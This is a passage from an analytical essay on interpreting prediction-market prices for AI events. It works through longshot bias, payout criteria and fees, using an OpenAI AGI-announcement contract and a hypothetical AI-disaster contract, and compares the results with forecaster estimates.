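The last row corresponds to a longshot discount of 20%, roughly what Polymarket's technology longshots returned. Detecting it would take 4,700 unrelated AI contracts at this price, and nobody will find that many. A fourfold underpricing would show up with far fewer contracts, so a modest but clean record could at least rule out the worst errors.

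Shared causes make even that difficult. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, 100 contracts provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. If all 100 lose, the ceiling on the underlying probability is roughly 45% instead of 3%. The formula behind this adjustment is only a rough guide for rare events.

When two people disagree about an unlikely event, a win for the one who gave it higher odds should count for more than a loss, but only by a limited amount. Christiano calculated this in a post about his disagreement with Yudkowsky, in which he gave AI an 8% chance of winning the gold and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If AI won, somebody who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, they should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, since 92% divided by 84% is about 1.1. It would take about eight such losses to cancel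 out one win.

At lower probabilities the difference is larger. To choose between a 3% chance and a 6% chance, a win doubles the odds in favour of 6%, while a loss changes them by a factor of only 0.94/0.97, or 0.97. About 22 losses cancel one win. A reader who has seen one 3-cent AI contract pay therefore needs to know whether five similar contracts lost or fifty did. (Christiano later decided that observers should update less than his formula implied, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the Olympiad.)

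### Why the hits are easy to remember

People talk about longshots that win and forget most of those that lose. Even if an exchange priced every contract correctly, an article that listed only the cheap contracts that paid out could make its prices look badly wrong.

If 20 unrelated contracts each have a true 3% chance of paying out, at least one will pay out 46% of the time, and at least three will pay out only 2% of the time. Three payouts would therefore be a good reason to suspect the prices, provided that the payouts had separate causes and somebody had written down the list of contracts beforehand.

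*Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reports that Polymarket gave Robert Prevost a 0.3% chance minutes before he became pope. That price may still have been reasonable, because a conclave always produces a winner and many candidates trade at low prices. If 100 cardinals each traded at 0.3 cents and those prices were right, one of them would win 30% of the time. A contract on an AI catastrophe is different because it isn't part of a set of outcomes one of which must happen.

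Excitement can also push prices too high. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) discusses an episode in which Polymarket and Kalshi both priced an exciting claim in the 40s to 50s, and attributes this to people who wanted the claim to be true and a shortage of informed money on the other side. People will expect AI prices to be too high if they remember that episode and too low if they remember the Olympiad.

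Christiano's forecasts are a small example of how selection works. He gave an 8% chance of a gold and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests, which by his rule was usually the sixth. In 2025 both companies' models failed the sixth problem. People who cite the Olympiad to show that low odds on AI are unreliable usually quote the 8% and leave out the 4%.

A better count would include every AI contract that cost less than 10 cents on a fixed date, such as a year before its deadline, even if nobody discussed it. It would record separately whether each contract paid and whether the underlying event happened by the deadline, and it would group contracts that depended on the same advance. Kalshi's Olympiad contract, at 30 cents, would not qualify. The superforecasters' 2.3% would be listed separately because nobody could trade at that number.

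## Combining the adjustments in two worked readings

Because so few AI contracts have resolved, a reader has to build an interval for each price from separate assumptions. It helps to make these assumptions in the following order.

1. Criterion: write down the event, and estimate c, the chance that it would lead to a payout in time.
2. Payout weight: choose k for that event.
3. Belief range: work out which probabilities would leave informed traders with no reason to buy or sell, given the fee and what money earns elsewhere.
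4. Longshot discount: if the price and subject match the contracts that researchers have measured, use their losses to place a best guess inside the range.
5. Interval: state the result together with the assumptions behind it.

The criterion comes first because k depends on it. If a contract pays on a government's finding, there must still be a government, so a payout is probably worth having. The payout weight has to be settled before the range, because the limits of the range are in dollars and need converting when a dollar changes in value. If u = R(q + F) is the most that a yes contract can be worth to informed traders who have declined to buy it, then

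ceiling on P(E) = (1/c) × u/(u + k(1 − u)).

When k is 1, this is u/c. The formula assumes that the event would change the value of money held elsewhere in the same way as it would change the value of the payout.

### Counting one cause twice

A longshot discount is calculated from buyers' actual losses, so it already includes everything that pushed the price up, such as sellers who stayed away because of fees or tied-up money, and enthusiasts who bought anyway. The Kalshi loss of over 60% also includes the fees themselves. The Polymarket returns exclude fees but still reflect any effect fees had on prices.

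Taking 15% off the 3-cent price for four years of lost interest, 20% off the result for enthusiasts, and then the 20.7% discount measured on Polymarket's technology longshots lowers the estimate to 1.6%. The measured discount alone gives 2.4%. The other two corrections are guesses at what caused that discount, so applying all three may count the same bias twice.

A four-year contract ties up money for much longer than the contracts in the data. The price floor is 14.5 cents at four years, compared with less than a tenth of a cent with a week to go. But this justifies adding only the difference between the effects of a short wait and a long one, which nobody has measured for AI contracts. The belief range already allows for that difference by extending down to zero.

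The payout weight is a separate adjustment. Nearly all resolved contracts paid out when money was worth about as much as before, so their losses don't reflect a change in its value.

### OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027

In late May 2026, a yes share in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 cost about 13 cents. The price had not moved far. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement in the following year. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed 14 cents in mid-May, and ClearMarket showed 12 cents on 3 June.

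The event here is the announcement itself, so c is 1. An announcement would do little to the holder's finances by the end of the year, so k is also about 1. With seven months left and money earning 4% a year elsewhere, R is 1.04^(7/12), or 1.023. Before fees, the limits are

1 − 1.023 × 87% = 11.0% and 1.023 × 13% = 13.3%.

Polymarket's technology fee at the time would have added about 0.45 cents for someone accepting an offer, which widens the range to 10.5–13.8%.

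The discount for contracts under 10 cents does not apply at 13 cents. Still, Polymarket contracts priced between 4 and 50 cents won less often than their prices implied, and the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi's prices converts a price of 13 cents to a probability of 11.7%. These results are a reason to favour the lower half of the range, but the fitted line replaces the adjustment for idle money, so the two should not be combined.

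Thin trading matters more. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* lists 504 traders and 3,371 transactions in June. It also lists $78,000 of volume over the contract's life and $9,139 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had $1.82 million of volume. In mid-May, the AGI price rose half a point over 24 hours in which, according to Orrery, $10 changed hands.

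If the best bid had been 11 cents and the best ask 15, the displayed price would still have been 13, but the range after fees would have been 8.5% to 15.9%. That assumed spread widens the range by more than the fee and the interest combined.

Kalshi's price doesn't narrow it much. In April, Solflare listed Kalshi's contract for the same deadline at 15 cents. If that price had held until late May, someone could have bought yes on Polymarket at 13 cents and no on Kalshi at 85, for 98 cents in total. Taker fees would have added about 1.3 cents, leaving a profit of 0.7 cents after seven months. The same money at 4% a year would have earned 2.3 cents, so a two-cent gap between the markets can last. The trade would also have carried some risk, because Kalshi relies on OpenAI for the outcome while Polymarket also accepts a consensus of credible reporting.

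In late May, one could fairly have said that the contract had about an 8% to 16% chance of paying out, assuming a four-cent spread and at least a few informed traders.

### The September briefing

The wording became a practical problem on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* relays an Axios report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

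Polymarket's rule requires OpenAI or an official representative to announce that the company has created AGI. The case for a payout is that OpenAI's president is surely an official representative, and that the press widely reported his remarks, for example in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. The case against is that he was giving a personal view. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that people looking back in a few years might decide AGI was created "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Formosa Deportiva also reports that, days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

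Two automated trackers had rated this risk differently in advance, but reading the rule would have been more useful than either rating. ClearMarket gave the rule a C because it lists several sources without specifying which takes precedence if they conflict. Orrery rated the contract low risk because it found no warning signs in the contract's metadata.

Loose claims to have achieved AGI were also common by then. In March, Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) described how little agreement there was on what the term means. Huang runs Nvidia, so his remark could not have triggered the contract, but the same words from Altman very likely would have.

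A change in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft may also have affected the chance of an AGI announcement. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches, the two companies removed that condition on 27 April. OpenAI then had less to gain from formally declaring AGI, but also less risk of a contractual dispute if it made the claim casually. Either effect could move the market price without any change in what the models can do.

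The 12-to-14-cent prices all predate the briefing. A later price would depend heavily on how traders expected the arbiters to treat Brockman's remarks, so the May interval should not be used for dates after the briefing.

### An AI disaster at 3 cents

The running example gives very different results for two kinds of disaster. One version of the contract pays if the government finds at least 10,000 deaths, as before, and the other pays on human extinction. Both assume that there is no trading fee and that money earns 4% a year elsewhere. Each row of the table shows the ceiling after one more adjustment.

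| Adjustment | Disaster with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Price at face value | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Criterion | 6.0%, with c at 50% | 3.0%, with c at 100% |
| Payout weight | 6.0%, with k at 1 | No ceiling, with k at 0 |
| Belief range | 0 to 7.0% | No ceiling |
| Longshot discount | Best guess 3.8%, ceiling unchanged | Does not apply |
| Result | 0 to 7.0% | The price sets no limit |

For extinction, c is 100% only because setting k to zero already accounts for nobody being left to pay or collect.

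The best guess for the disaster with survivors starts with the technology discount, which lowers the 3-cent price to 2.4%. Subtracting half a percentage point for findings that wrongly blame AI, then dividing by 50%, gives 3.8%. This guess is weak because the discount comes from technology bets that were mostly much shorter. Extinction has no usable record at all, because no contract on it could ever be recorded as resolving yes.

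The next table shows how much each assumption matters in the version with survivors by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Settings | Ceiling on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it leads to a payout in time | 90% or 10% | 3.9% or 35% |
| Payout weight | 2 or 0.5 | 3.6% or 13.6% |
| Fee per contract | None or 2 cents | 7.0% or 11.7% |
| Return elsewhere | 0% or 8% a year | 6.0% or 8.2% |

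The chance of a payout affects the ceiling most. Errors in that chance and in the payout weight also multiply, so the ceiling is 68% when the chance is 10% and the weight is 0.5. Replacing the 20.7% longshot discount with a 60% one lowers the best guess from 3.8% to 1.4% but does not change the ceiling. Finding out how long governments take to publish such findings would therefore help a reader more than looking for a more exact discount.

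For extinction, the payout weight decides the result by itself, whatever the fee, the interest rate or the discount.

### Checking neighbouring prices

Comparing related contracts can reveal some errors. Prices should never fall as the deadline moves later, and Kalshi's AGI contracts met this condition in April. A contract on at least 10,000 deaths can't be worth more than one on at least 1,000. Both comparisons hold whatever a dollar would be worth after a catastrophe, so they are especially useful for contracts on catastrophes.

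Manifold's users broke the second rule. Around early 2025, in a series of questions about how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029, they put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at 55% and the chance of at least 10,000 at 56%. A trader could have bought yes on the smaller toll and no on the larger for a total of 99 cents in play money. At least one of the two bets would have paid a dollar, and both would have if the toll fell in between. Most questions in the series had fewer than 15 traders, and apparently none of them had taken the guaranteed profit.

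With real money and a four-year wait, much larger contradictions could persist. If the exchange paid no interest, correcting the error would not be worthwhile until the wrongly ordered prices were 14.5 cents apart.

A bigger problem is that sites can disagree widely on similar questions. At about the same time, the Metaculus forecast was 25% for an AI malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. Manifold's probability was 55%, even though its question covered three fewer years and didn't count financial damage. Metaculus excluded disasters caused by human negligence, which could explain part of the difference. But the gap is so large that neither forecast is a useful check on a real-money price until the reader knows why they differ.

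Two Manifold questions on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 13% and 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written the first so that it would be cancelled in 2027, before anyone knew the answer. Traders on his question could therefore gain only by predicting price movements, while those on the other had the usual reason to bet on no. Other Manifold questions put extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 at 12% or 13%. Combined with the price on Yudkowsky's question, these prices would imply almost no risk after 2030, which few people believe.

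Metaculus forecasts are more consistent with each other. Forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if it did. Multiplying these gives a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale. Forecasters also gave a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, which implies a 6.6% chance of AI killing that many. A separate forecast for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people was 2%, which is rightly lower because that outcome is more extreme. The forecasts are consistent, but they could still all be too high or too low.

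### Comparing the ceiling with forecasters' estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about larger disasters than the one in the example. Its superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. These estimates can't contradict a 7% ceiling on the chance of 10,000 deaths, because a smaller disaster has to be at least as likely as a larger one.

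For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. Spreading the risk evenly over the 78 years gives about 0.02% and 0.16% for a four-year period. A 3-cent price on an extinction contract would be about 150 times the superforecasters' estimate and 19 times the experts'. This gap is no reason to think traders know something the forecasters don't, because the interest traders give up by tying up money to bet against extinction could by itself keep the price at 3 cents.

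The forecasters' numbers are unreliable too. Both groups underestimated later AI progress, and people's estimates of small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question gave different examples or asked for odds instead of percentages. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts may have been reluctant to give very different numbers.

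Newer estimates can be much higher. In an interview published on 16 November 2026 and covered in Japanese by HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He meant AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but was speaking for himself. He based the estimate partly on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He also cited an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace on tasks with clear scores, though METR could not publish some of the data behind that figure. One person's forecast isn't enough reason to reject a market price, but Christiano had given the Olympiad gold only an 8% chance, so he doesn't always expect progress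 to come early.

We can test his estimate against the ceiling. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and at most a 7% chance over four years of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, then the chance of such a disaster given superintelligence that soon is at most 21%. Someone who accepts the one in three but thinks 40% is more realistic than 21% should expect at least a 13% chance of disaster. They should recheck the assumptions behind the 7%, starting with the chance of a payout, before concluding that either the traders or Christiano must be wrong.

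### Reporting the result

A reader could report the example this way: "Yes cost 3 cents with four years to go. If half of such disasters would lead to a payout in time, and informed traders had a chance to buy, the probability is at most about 7%. Past overpricing of technology contracts suggests a figure nearer 4%, but few of those contracts ran for years." The report should also include the date of the price and whether 3 cents was the ask or the midpoint.

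The limits of 0 and 7% don't by themselves make any value between them more likely than another, so the midpoint of 3.5% is not an estimate. The range is also not a 95% confidence interval. For extinction, saying that the price sets no limit is better than reporting "0 to 100%", which could look like a measured result.

Whether a 7% ceiling is small depends on the decision. At the $10 million per death used in one Manifold disaster question, 10,000 deaths are a loss of $100 billion. A precaution that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth at most 0.1 × 7% × $100 billion, or $700 million. The ceiling would therefore be enough to reject it if it cost $2 billion, at least if preventing this disaster were its only benefit. If it cost $100 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, but the interval extends to both sides of 1%, so we can't settle that decision from the price.

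The forecasters in the 2022 tournament treated the probability of AI extinction and the funding for reducing AI risk as separate questions. The superforecasters thought AI extinction this century had well under a 1% chance, but both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. In the survey after the tournament, however, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts.
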